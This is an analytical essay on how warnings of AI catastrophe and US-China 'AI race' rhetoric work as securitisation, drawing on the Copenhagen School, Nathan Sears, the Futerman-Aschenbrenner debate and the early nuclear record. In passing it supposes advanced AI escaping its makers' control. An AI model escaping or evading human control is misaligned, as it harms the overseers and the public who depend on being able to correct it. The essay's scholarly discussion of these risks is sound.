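# How Warnings of AI Catastrophe Affect Security Policy, Public Opinion and Arms Races

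## What securitisation means and what is claimed about AI

Since 2023, prominent AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies have publicly warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Some of their critics think the warnings are themselves dangerous, because a government that believes them may turn to secrecy, an arms race or force. Scholars of international relations call the process these critics fear securitisation, in which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics.

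The best-known warning is a single sentence, the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released on 30 May 2023. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award in computing, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Scientists in China also signed, as The Decoder reported in *Existential risk*. The signatories did not blame any country or ask for special powers.

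Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, also spoke of survival on 8 September 2026, but he meant America's survival, and the danger he described was China getting ahead in AI. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said at an event run by the news site Breitbart, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He added that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* also quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

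### The Copenhagen School's account

Both remarks fit a scheme that Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998 in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. The three were colleagues at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, so their approach is known as the Copenhagen School. They built on the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that some sentences perform an act instead of describing one. A person who says "I promise", for example, has thereby promised. Wæver had already applied this idea to security in 1995, arguing in *Securitization and Desecuritization* that an official who uses the word "security" about a development "claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary" against it.

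The scheme has five parts: the securitising actor, who makes the claim; the referent object, which the actor says is in danger and deserves to survive; the threat; the audience the actor has to convince; and the extraordinary measures the actor wants licence to take, such as secrecy, emergency powers or force. The referent object is often a state, but it can be an industry, a religious community or a species. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the 1998 book, stresses that presenting an issue as a threat to survival is a securitising move, which becomes securitisation only if the audience accepts it.

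In the 2023 statement, the actors are researchers and executives, the referent object is humanity (a claim on that scale is called macrosecuritisation) and the threat is AI. It is a weak securitising move. Although the signatories used the language of survival ("extinction"), they also used the language of budgets ("priority") and placed AI alongside two other dangers, not above them. Bessent's remark is a much purer example. Wæver's test for a security problem was whether leaving it unsolved would make all other questions irrelevant, and "nothing else would matter" is close to a paraphrase of that. The actor was a cabinet member, the referent object was a nation and the threat was a named state. According to The Straits Times's reading of the speech, his audience included Americans who object to data centres near their homes.

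Governments can also take a danger seriously without securitising it. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) distinguish a language of threat, which justifies secrecy and unconstrained action, from a language of risk, which justifies precautions and safety margins. Treating a danger as a risk doesn't require an enemy or an emergency, and aviation regulators work this way every day.

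### When a securitising move fails

A speech does not securitise an issue if the audience rejects it. Baele and Thomson's *Securitization Theory* lists the speaker's legitimacy and a favourable setting among the conditions for success. Acceptance is harder to define. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), criticises Buzan and his co-authors for requiring only enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible, without making clear how to assess it. One scholar proposed a change of policy as the sign of acceptance, but policies change by degrees, so someone has to decide how much change is enough.

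An actor may also have several audiences. According to work cited by Balzacq and colleagues, Tony Blair failed to win over the public on invading Iraq in 2003 but won Parliament's agreement, and that formal approval was enough. The enabling audience is the body whose consent empowers the actor. For AI, that body is some mix of legislators, ministers and officials, so a poll in which most people say they fear extinction would not by itself show that anyone has securitised AI.

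Securitisation can also fail because those in power are unwilling to attempt it. For decades, the communist governments of Eastern Europe could label opposition a security matter and crush it. Wæver argues that in 1989 the regimes lost support within their own elites, and when the crisis came, nobody wanted to take the lead in calling for order. He adds that even attempting a securitising move puts the speaker's authority at risk.

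### Desecuritisation

The Cold War led Wæver to favour "less security, more politics!", although in ordinary speech more security is always better. *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (Hansen, 2012) quotes the 1998 definition of desecuritisation as "the shifting of issues out of emergency mode" and back into normal political bargaining. The model was détente, in which Willy Brandt's West Germany set out to stabilise the division of Europe in order to overcome it later. This took away some of the Eastern regimes' excuses for treating contact with the West as an attack.

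Hansen finds that scholars have used "desecuritisation" to mean four different things. People may stop describing a conflict in security terms while it continues, resolve it outright, or replace one threat with another. The issue may also drop out of politics altogether, along with the people it endangers. Replacement is the most important of these to watch for with AI, because if officials stopped talking about extinction, they could start treating a rival's lead as the threat instead.

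Wæver's 1995 chapter also anticipates much of the argument that critics now make about AI. He advised campaigners against presenting environmental damage as a security threat, even though the label mobilises people and money. States practise security as a contest of wills, whereas environmental harm is generally unintended. The label also brings in centralised state bodies that are badly suited to the work. And it encourages people to think in terms of us and them, a point he took from the political scientist Daniel Deudney, which draws attention away from their own country's share in the problem. Some critics reply, as Critical Legal Thinking notes, that the climate crisis is dire enough to deserve securitisation, so that governments can mobilise the necessary resources.

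Advanced AI falls between these positions. If a system escapes its makers' control, the result resembles an environmental accident because nobody intended it, whereas a state that uses AI as a weapon acts deliberately, as an army does. A government can shift from worrying about the accident to worrying about the rival while using the same vocabulary, so the environmental analogy probably understates the danger the critics have in mind.

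### Accuracy, sincerity and effect

People who argue about AI warnings tend to confuse three questions: whether a warning is accurate, whether the speaker believes it, and what it causes. Answering one does not answer the others.

Whether a claim about AI is accurate depends on facts about AI. A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts that the first country to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that the country could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. He argues that Chinese laboratories follow closely behind American ones, and that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either. If he is right, Bessent's claim is false, but a government could still act on it.

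Some warnings about AI have raised doubts about the speaker's sincerity. In the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), the Los Angeles Times asked whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy. People who warn about China face similar suspicions. Alex Karp, head of the data company Palantir, has said that Americans will have "far fewer rights" if their country is not in the lead, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false, and a sincere warning can do as much harm as a cynical one.

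The quotation from Karp appears in Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion piece of October 2026 that shows how easy it is to confuse the three questions. The piece calls the China threat "a performative manipulation", finds the danger from Chinese supremacy "unclear", and warns that the rhetoric will bring repression and hatred. These claims may be true, but the polls it cites, in which Americans say they dislike data centres, bear only on why politicians might want a Chinese threat, not on what the rhetoric causes.

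Scholars of securitisation deliberately set aside whether a portrayal of danger is accurate. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that a successful securitising move shows that the portrayal persuaded people, not that the danger is real. It does not show that the danger is imaginary either.

### The claim about AI, link by link

The charge that AI warnings lead to arms races compresses at least five steps, and each of them can fail.

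1. **Warnings raise the perceived stakes.** The organisers of the 2023 statement wanted this. Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. The link fails if people shrug, or if they were already worried.
2. **Governments accept the stakes.** It fails if officials take the warnings for hype, or repeat them in speeches and change nothing else.
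3. **Governments treat a rival, and not the technology, as the threat.** It fails if they conclude that a dangerous system would be dangerous whoever built it.
4. **Governments adopt extraordinary measures.** It fails if they pass ordinary laws instead, with published rules and courts to enforce them.
5. **Rivals respond in kind.** It fails if the rival is unconvinced, unable to compete or willing to negotiate.

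The argument depends mostly on link 3, and an advocate of winning the race has given the clearest account of how it might work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in 2024 both that humanity might destroy itself with superintelligence and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the contest with China. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he reasons that governments convinced enough about advanced AI to take its safety risks seriously would also see that military and economic predominance depended on it, so a safety treaty "seems fanciful". This is the mechanism the critics fear, and Aschenbrenner wants America to act on it. Beall (2025) likewise told a US House committee that the country was in two races with China, one for commercial dominance and an unprecedented one towards superintelligence.

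Rivalry between countries might have led to the same result without warnings of extinction. Bessent did not mention extinction. Transformer traces the Biden administration's restrictions on chip sales to China partly to the belief that whichever country first reached artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks) would gain irreversible dominance. An official can hold this belief about power while thinking talk of human extinction absurd. Critics who blame the warnings therefore have to show that governments would have behaved differently without them.

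Link 5 rests on an older idea, the security dilemma. When a state arms itself for defence, its neighbours cannot tell this from preparation for attack, so they arm as well, and everyone ends up less safe. Days before Bessent's remarks, Victor Gao of the Centre for China and Globalisation told a conference in Malaysia that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". NDTV Profit quotes him giving this as the reason for China's own drive for leadership. Gao is a think-tank official and does not speak for the Chinese state, but his reasoning mirrors Bessent's.

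If each of the five steps had a 70% chance of happening, given the ones before it, all five would happen about one time in six. But the critics' argument does not require all five. Secrecy and emergency powers do damage at home whether or not a rival reacts. A rival's reaction can also raise the perceived stakes again, so a second round starts from a higher level than the first.

The opposite hypothesis has the same first two links but differs at the third. Warnings raise the stakes and governments accept them, but because governments see the technology as a danger to everyone, they slow down, regulate and talk to their rivals, who do the same. Some recent events fit this hypothesis as well as the other. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping telling a conference in July that AI should always remain "under human control", and then, in his next sentence, opposing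 the "overstretching" of national security in the field. The Straits Times article that carried Bessent's warning also reported that Washington and Beijing were preparing talks on AI safety. A government may well respond in both ways at once. It may also respond in neither, and a warning that does not change policy is evidence against both hypotheses.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different links. In survey experiments, researchers show different messages to randomly assigned groups, which lets them establish cause and effect at link 1 and test whether a message raises support for the measures in link 4. However, the public's answers to a questionnaire don't show what a cabinet will do. Policy texts help with links 2 and 3 because they record which dangers and adversaries officials are prepared to name, though officials may not believe what they write. Only the conduct of governments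 since 2023 bears directly on links 4 and 5 for AI itself, but trade disputes and military rivalry pushed in the same direction over the same years, so the effect of warnings is hard to isolate. Historians can follow the chain to its end for earlier technologies, but there are few cases and none is quite like AI. Game models show how rivals would act at link 5 given certain beliefs and payoffs, but not whether real governments hold those beliefs. Studies of preventive attack, meaning an attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, cover the most extreme measure in link 4 and when a state might think it worthwhile. Theory gives reasons to expect link 3 to hold or break, but no measure of how often it does either.

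## Why it matters whether the nation or humanity is said to be threatened

The critics' argument depends mostly on whether governments come to see a rival, rather than the technology, as the threat. Either fear could justify extraordinary measures, but fear of a rival would favour building the strongest systems first, while fear of the technology would favour stopping anyone from building them. Theorists who worry about AI warnings therefore ask which fear tends to prevail when both are present, and whether people who warn that AI threatens humanity end up helping those who warn about a rival.

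### Macrosecuritisation

The Copenhagen School at first expected little securitisation on humanity's behalf. It concentrated on what it calls the middle level of world politics, where states and other large groups treat one another as friends or enemies and can easily present each other as threats. Someone who speaks for all of humanity struggles to find an audience, since humanity has no parliament or cabinet to grant the powers the speaker wants. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) covers the level above, which the school had neglected, and introduces the idea of macrosecuritisation to describe securitisation there.

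Buzan and Wæver use the term "macrosecuritisation" for threats to humanity and to other things larger than any one state. During the Cold War, each side claimed to defend something of this kind, such as the free world or socialism, from the other. Buzan and Wæver also examined how large securitisations organise smaller ones, an arrangement they call a security constellation. A powerful enough macrosecuritisation makes local quarrels less of a priority, as the Cold War often did with regional rivalries. A shared fear can thus restrain states that distrust each other. Cold War allies feared a common enemy, though, while the hope with AI is that fear of a technology could have the same effect.

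### Sears on why great powers fail to agree

In *Existential Security*, the political scientist Nathan Sears (2020) proposed a security policy that puts the survival of humankind first. He thought that treating threats to humanity as matters of national security could make them worse. In his later doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, he asked why states so rarely take extraordinary action on humanity's behalf.

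He looked at ten dangers that somebody had presented as threats to all of humanity. He counted a case as a success if the great powers came to agree that the danger threatened humanity and called for extraordinary action. In a failure, a credible speaker warned of the danger and proposed a way to address it, but states did not respond in a way "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger". Four cases were successes, at least in part: nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause). The six failures were the international control of atomic energy, the later campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons, global warming, the climate emergency, biodiversity loss and AI.

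Sears argues that because no world body can act for humanity, the great powers decide how to respond to existential threats. They can see the danger as one to humanity, which calls for mutual restraint, or as one to the nation, which calls for strength. According to the abstract in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page on the Effective Altruism Forum, which view prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, how much influence each view's domestic backers have over the state, and what political leaders themselves believe about the threats. Macrosecuritisation fails when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat". Sears tested this explanation in detail on three cases: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014.

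The coding is open to dispute. In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute by a colleague at Cambridge, Belfield (2023) asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success when the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention succeeded if success means reaching agreement, but probably not if it means reducing the danger, which is the standard Sears's definition of failure suggests. Belfield also finds one case missing, the control of anti-ballistic missiles, where the great powers did agree and cooperate. Sears's verdict on AI is limited by its timing. He died more than two months before the extinction statement of May 2023, so he was judging how states had responded to a much smaller body of warnings.

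A harder problem is that talk of national survival may not be what makes leaders reject agreements. If a rising power unsettles the balance, leaders in the established power will talk more about national survival and be less willing to sign agreements that constrain them. The two would occur together even if the talk had no effect, and in that case persuading leaders to talk about humanity would change little. With three close studies and three conditions, Sears could not easily separate the effect of the talk from that of the circumstances that favoured it.

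Sears's thesis also doesn't show that warnings about humanity do harm. In the failures he studies, those warnings lost to a competing fear. Critics of AI alarm would also have to show that the warnings supplied the fear their competitors then used, which Sears's explanation doesn't require.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears but explains failed warnings by timing and incentives. It argues that existentially dangerous technologies can become so embedded that states no longer find it practical to give them up. When the atomic bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity, and by the time most of them saw the danger, institutions had grown up around it. The author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, adds that nuclear deterrence seems to make major wars rarer but far more destructive, so each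 generation enjoys most of the benefit and leaves much of the expected harm to its successors. AI could follow the same path if every new system looked profitable and only slightly dangerous. On this account, a warning can fail because the danger in any one year looks small, whether the speaker says the nation or humanity is threatened.

Others doubt that defending humanity is so safe. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, point out that people who claimed to speak for humanity and civilisation in the past often excluded others, classing them with nature as "savages". They also warn that whoever defines humanity and chooses how to protect it gains enormous power. A dominant state could present its own interests as everyone's, and liberal states have already justified wars as a way of protecting human life. A campaign to stop superintelligence could also end in force, with the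 powerful deciding who may build what. Hobson and Corry don't estimate how likely this is, but the danger does follow from the alarm itself, because nobody could claim the authority to protect humanity unless it was said to be threatened.

### Futerman against Aschenbrenner

Leopold Aschenbrenner fears both dangers and sees an American lead as the way to protect everyone. In his chapter summaries in BMann Consulting's *Situational Awareness*, he calls the control of AI systems much smarter than people an unsolved but solvable problem, and says failure during a rapid burst of progress "could easily be catastrophic". He thinks a lead would provide time to solve it. The United States could spend an extra six months making superintelligence safe if it were one or two years ahead, but not if it were only one or two months ahead. He also predicts that Washington will take over the work in some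 form by 2027 or 2028. If a safety treaty is as fanciful as he believes, a country that slows down gives up the protection of its lead and gets nothing in return.

In July 2024, Gideon Futerman used Sears's thesis to criticize this reasoning in *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name Deogin (Futerman, 2024). He first looks at what Aschenbrenner says is in danger, counting 31 uses of "national security" in *Situational Awareness* and six of "humanity". He finds that only one of the seven uses of "existential" clearly refers to the danger that AI poses to humanity, while three describe the race with China. Futerman accepts that Aschenbrenner wants to protect the whole free world and probably believes that this would protect everybody. But he argues that in practice this view looks very much like nationalism, as it did in the Cold War.

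#### Does the essay help to create the race?

Futerman calls the essay performative, meaning that it helps to bring about the world it claims to describe. He bases this partly on the expense of building AGI, which is huge even by Aschenbrenner's own estimates. If Aschenbrenner has underestimated it by even one or two orders of magnitude, only an enormous government project could pay for AGI. Governments spend on that scale when they think their survival depends on it. Without that fear, Futerman argues, the project might never start, AGI would arrive much later, and states would lose little by pausing, since they would only be giving up an expense they had not wanted. Once officials believe that survival depends on supremacy, they will race even if no serious competitor exists.

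The more of the money companies can raise themselves, the weaker the argument is. The timing also weakens it, because the Biden administration began restricting chip sales to China in 2022 and Aschenbrenner didn't publish until June 2024. He may have strengthened a rivalry, but he cannot have started it.

However, rivals also hear what is said. Hanania raises this worry in the title of *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant?* Buzan and Wæver give an older example. George W. Bush called his response to the attacks of September 2001 a "crusade" once and quickly backed away from the word, but Osama bin Laden went on to cite it at least five times. It is unclear whether bin Laden would have acted differently without it.

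#### Does the national story defeat the other one?

Futerman's next premise, taken from Sears, is that protecting the nation competes with protecting humanity for priority, and that the usual means of protecting a nation, such as deterrence and military strength, are poor protection against a technology that endangers everyone. National securitisation also makes decisions more secret, which reduces the influence of scientists who worry about safety. Futerman's best objection to Aschenbrenner's plan is that a lead in AI helps safety only if the government is willing to use it to slow down. Advisers would have to persuade security officials to ease off after convincing them that the country must win to survive, and officials in a race are bad at noticing that they are ahead.

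Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, writes that the two kinds of security are often intertwined, because a catastrophe for humanity would also defeat the nation's aim of surviving. Futerman himself relies on this overlap. He reasons that if superintelligence would overturn nuclear deterrence, each great power has a selfish reason to prevent anyone from building it. The agreement he imagines would rest on good surveillance and an implicit threat of force, much as national security does. His main objection, then, is to the belief that one side can win. Two governments that care only about their own countries might still cooperate if each thought the race could not be won.

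#### Can experts influence which story wins?

Futerman thinks they can, so he holds Aschenbrenner responsible for the side he took. Scientists have argued, with varying success, that the ozone hole, nuclear winter and climate change threatened humanity. He thinks AI safety researchers are in a stronger position than most of these predecessors. They have more money, and in 2024 some held influential posts, including Jason Matheny at the research organisation RAND and Paul Christiano at the US AI Safety Institute. The companies have also publicly acknowledged that their products could threaten humanity, which makes the danger harder for them to deny.

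The same record includes the atomic scientists of the 1940s, who lost despite their great prestige and were, in Futerman's words, "utterly outmanoeuvred". He also concedes that the national story may be easier to promote for AI, because states have long treated the technology as a route to supremacy. Experts can clearly take part in the contest, but the cases don't show that they decide its outcome, and the scientists who succeeded may have been asking for things that governments could grant with little sacrifice.

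#### The replies

Several readers thought Futerman had proved less than he claimed. One agreed that Aschenbrenner had not shown his conclusion to be inevitable, but said the opposite conclusion wasn't inevitable either, and thought Aschenbrenner was still more likely to be right about what to do. Another thought the real disagreement was about engineering. Aschenbrenner is confident that researchers could solve the control problem within months if they had enough of a lead, and anyone who shares that confidence will find his plan much more attractive.

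Futerman wrote that national securitisation was "definitionally" dangerous because it leads to macrosecuritisation failure, which Sears defines as including a failure to deal with the threat. A reader objected that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition. Futerman conceded that he had worded the point poorly, called the definition slippery, and said he could imagine macrosecuritisation failing while governments still acted effectively. His concession leaves ordinary regulation as a possible route to safety.

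The same reader was moving towards Aschenbrenner's side for practical reasons. He thought that, with so much political opposition to AI safety, national security officials might be the only people who could win over Republicans, even though approaching them would almost inevitably lead to a Manhattan Project for AI. Futerman answered that losing hope in one strategy doesn't justify choosing another with a worse record.

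In a separate discussion, a critic complained that Aschenbrenner seemed to be trying to write a narrative into existence, with talk of inevitability and of a small elite who understood what was coming. Someone replied that these were empirical claims, and that anyone who thought them wrong should explain why. A reply on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, takes this harder approach, asking policymakers to examine the essay's assumptions. It also notes that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

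The demand is fair, but securitisation theory alone cannot meet it. A forecast of a bank run can be accurate and also cause the run, so showing that a claim helps bring about what it describes does not show that it is false. If China would race whatever Americans wrote, Futerman's advice could leave the United States behind and without an agreement. Aschenbrenner's advice would waste a chance for mutual restraint if China would hold back when others did. The dispute depends on facts about China, costs and how hard it is to make AI safe, which a theory of how people talk cannot provide.

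### What risk-based framing gives up

Some scholars would rather avoid both stories. Olaf Corry introduced the term "riskification" in 2012 for presenting a danger as a risk instead of a threat. Hobson and Corry explain that a threat looms and causes harm directly, whereas a risk lies in the conditions that make future harm possible. Thomas Diez, Franziskus von Lucke and Zehra Wellmann later applied the distinction to climate politics, and also separated dangers to the planet from dangers to territories and to individuals. Either a planetary or a national danger can therefore appear as a risk.

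A speaker who says that a rival's laboratory is months away from a decisive AI weapon is describing a threat, and the obvious response is to beat the rival or stop it. If the speaker says instead that many laboratories test their AI systems poorly and guard them badly, that describes a risk, which calls for better testing and security at home as much as abroad. Futerman notes that AI safety researchers have worked mostly on responses to risk, including technical standards, evaluations and legal obligations. People with different values can continue to debate these measures.

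Governments that weigh a technology's costs and benefits in the ordinary way act with less urgency. Futerman says they do not usually resort to extraordinary measures such as an international pause. He thinks AGI could be an exception, because its expense might make a pause attractive even without strong macrosecuritisation, provided that states avoid extreme national securitisation. Even so, he suspects that successful macrosecuritisation would be safer in the long run than the milder approaches. Belfield writes that securitisation may be necessary to motivate action and cooperation, although leaders could use it to justify bad policies. The lock-in argument shows the risk of the ordinary approach more clearly, because regulators who weigh each year's small chance of disaster against that year's profits could approve every step towards a catastrophe.

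Just securitisation theory, a branch of ethics, offers a rule for when to securitise an issue. According to *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, securitisation is permissible when it is expected to be the best option, but it becomes a duty only after plausible and less harmful alternatives have failed. This works for dangers with early warning signs, but the duty would arise too late if the first clear failure of regulation were also the catastrophe.

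Describing a danger as a risk rather than a threat can also lead to harsh measures. A threat ends, but a government that treats every possible future harm as a security matter may never stop finding new ones. Hobson and Corry give the example of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), which considers technologies so destructive that civilisation might need extensive surveillance and policing to survive them. They see this as risk and security merging into something worse than either. Risk-based framing protects normal politics only where someone has limited what precaution can justify.

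### Safety thresholds for military AI

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), both at the AI Now Institute, discuss those limits in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They accuse AI companies and safety organisations of using an arms race and speculative existential risks to weaken the standards that military systems should meet. Their accusation concerns the risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody has to act.

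The standard comes from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the field of nuclear risk analysis. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the ordinary risks that people accept. Starr also distinguished two ways of valuing harm. On an individual scale, one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. On a societal scale, the two are equal because the total is the same. He thought autocracies and armies relied too heavily on the societal scale, while democracies mixed the two. In a democracy, experts should measure the risk and leave the public and its representatives to decide how much is acceptable.

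Governments have not agreed on such thresholds for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that technologists have instead decided for themselves how much risk is tolerable, and have changed the meaning of "safety", "safety case" and "red-teaming". In established engineering, a safety claim concerns a specific system in a specific use. The looser terms, they say, let developers appear to meet military standards while making claims that nobody can verify. They expect this to harm the United States, because its adversaries could exploit unreliable and insecure systems.

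Their history counts against any simple claim that alarm lowers standards. Starr set strict limits even though he worked in the middle of a nuclear arms race and supported the bombing of Japan, so fear for national survival was evidently compatible with careful engineering. They attribute much of the present difference to missing thresholds, commercial lobbying and hype. One of their examples is the Department of Government Efficiency, where promises that AI could run much of the federal government served to discredit career civil servants without anyone needing to fear extinction.

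They also treat two kinds of alarm as one. Fear that China will get ahead is a reason to put AI into service quickly, while fear that AI will escape human control is, on its face, a reason for stricter thresholds. They could still be right about the damage done by warnings of extinction, which could draw attention to remote dangers while a targeting system with an ordinary error rate goes into use. But that harm would come from distraction rather than an arms race. Their evidence better supports the claim that people who wanted faster adoption found the language of safety and survival convenient.

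### Emergency powers

Luke Kemp, a researcher on catastrophic risk, argues more broadly that politicians tend to seek more power in a crisis (Kemp, 2021). He made this argument in *The 'Stomp Reflex'*, a BBC Future article written during the pandemic, when 32 countries had used their militaries to enforce Covid-19 rules.

Military enforcement during a pandemic is not necessarily abuse, so the number of countries shows only how common the measure was. *Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) comes closer to a test by comparing how countries fare after natural disasters, and finds that basic human rights suffer more where governments can easily declare a state of emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. That fits Kemp's claim and suggests that governments already wanted more power before the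 disaster.

An alarm can cause a loss of rights even when the government uses it as a pretext. A leader who has always wanted to ban protests may be unable to do so until an emergency gives him an excuse. Even if a state already wanted a power, the alarm did harm if the state could not have got the power without it. Bjørnskov and Voigt's finding suggests that whether a state needs an alarm to get such powers depends heavily on law, since the same disaster does more damage to rights where an emergency is easy to declare.

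However, governments respond to earthquakes and pandemics after they happen, whereas the catastrophe that AI researchers warn about has not happened. A prediction may give leaders much less licence than a disaster, particularly if the public doubts it. Kemp's argument applies most naturally to what governments might do after a serious AI accident, and only by extension to the effects of a warning beforehand.

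Declaring an emergency can also narrow what a government tries to achieve. Mike Hulme, who writes about climate change, argues that declaring a climate emergency focuses policy on reaching net-zero emissions by a fixed date, at the expense of other goals important to human welfare. A government that measured its AI policy by how many months it was ahead of China would make the same mistake. It could do so without wanting more power, so Hulme's argument is better evidence than Kemp's that emergency talk itself can distort a decision.

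### What theory cannot settle

All ten of Sears's dangers came with a warning about humanity, so researchers can use them to compare warnings that succeeded with warnings that failed, but not to compare cases with and without a warning. To learn whether the warning itself matters, they would have to study similar technologies that nobody described as a danger to humanity and see whether states raced for those too. States have competed over weapons that they did not believe could end humanity.

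The order of events could also help show whether the warnings changed policy. If officials asked for secrecy, money or restrictions on a rival before they took warnings of extinction seriously, the warnings were at most an excuse. If they changed their plans after hearing the warnings, and gave the danger to humanity as the reason for beating the rival, that would be the mechanism the critics describe. A theory can fit either sequence, so finding out which one took place requires archival research. Many of the first atomic powers' archives are now open.

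## The nuclear record, 1939–1987

Scientists, generals, politicians and film-makers raised alarms about nuclear weapons between 1939 and 1987. The governments that heard them kept records, so historians can compare what officials wanted before a warning with what they did afterwards. Some who raised alarms feared that an enemy would get ahead, some feared that the weapons would destroy everyone, and several feared both at different times.

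### The German bomb

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that he had prepared with Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany. Einstein wrote that research on uranium might soon lead to extremely powerful bombs, and he asked the government to keep in touch with the physicists and help them find money. According to the summary in the US Department of Energy's *August 2, 1939*, he also wrote that Germany had stopped selling uranium and had physicists working on it. Einstein was making a private securitising move about a rival power, addressed to one man who could act on it. He did not suggest that the bomb endangered humanity.

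Roosevelt acted slowly. Einstein's letter did not reach him until mid-October because war had broken out in Europe, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*. He then set up the Briggs Advisory Committee, which Letters of Note's *Einstein's one great mistake* (2009) describes as slowly evolving into the Manhattan Project. The committee's first research grant was $6,000. Roosevelt approved a serious effort only in October 1941, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible, so the Americans might well have built one without Einstein. This makes the letter less important, but not the fear of a German bomb, which had also led the British to begin their work.

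In 1942, the German army gave up hope of building a bomb during the war. An American intelligence mission that searched captured laboratories had good evidence of this by the end of 1944, but the Manhattan Project continued. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, asked to leave when he learned that the Germans had given up, but hardly anyone followed him. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first bomb test.

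Fear of Germany had helped to start the project, but by then the people running it had other reasons to continue. The United States was still fighting Japan and had spent about $2 billion on the bomb. Leslie Groves, the general in charge, testified in 1954 that he had come to regard Russia as the enemy within about two weeks of taking over in 1942.

Einstein came to regret his part. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes him as saying that he "would have never lifted a finger" if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. The essay *Are you really in a race?* presents the Manhattan Project as a sprint based on a mistake and as a caution for people who think they are in a race to build AI. This judgment is a little hard on the physicists of 1939, since Germany did have a uranium project and nobody outside could tell how far it would go. Advice to keep checking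 on the rival would not have been enough. The Americans did check on Germany, but nobody in authority was willing to stop because of what they learned.

### The atomic scientists and the Baruch Plan

After Hiroshima, many of the same physicists tried to protect humanity by frightening the public. They founded a federation to lobby Congress and started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago. In January 1946, Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, told readers of a popular magazine that he was writing to scare them. *One World or None*, a book of essays published that March, included pieces by Einstein, Szilárd and Robert Oppenheimer. In it, Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described what a single bomb would do to Manhattan. The scientists proposed international control of atomic energy, and some wanted a world government.

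This alarm resembles the 2023 extinction statement more than any other nuclear alarm does, because the people who had built the technology warned that it threatened humanity.

The scientists won part of what they wanted at home. They helped defeat a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic research, and the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 put the work under a civilian commission. But the act also imposed strict secrecy, which most of the scientists opposed. It cut off America's wartime partners in Britain and allowed the death penalty for some betrayals of atomic secrets. The exposure of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that February probably did much more to produce these secrecy rules than the scientists' warnings did.

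The attempt to put atomic energy under international control failed. Two panels under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making material for bombs. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan at the United Nations, added that no great power should be able to veto the punishment of violators. On 14 June 1946 he told the delegates that they were choosing "between the quick and the dead." Under his version, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying the weapons first. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk, and less than two weeks later the Americans began a series of atomic tests at Bikini. The UN commission approved Baruch's plan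 in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

In *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), the historian Paul Boyer argues that the scientists' campaign then backfired. They had taught Americans to imagine their own cities in ruins, expecting frightened people to support international control. When control failed, the fear remained, and advocates of nuclear superiority and a crusade against communism could present those policies as protection. Boyer faults the scientists for relying on fear, which makes people want safety but doesn't lead them to any particular way of achieving it, though he does not accuse them of wanting this outcome.

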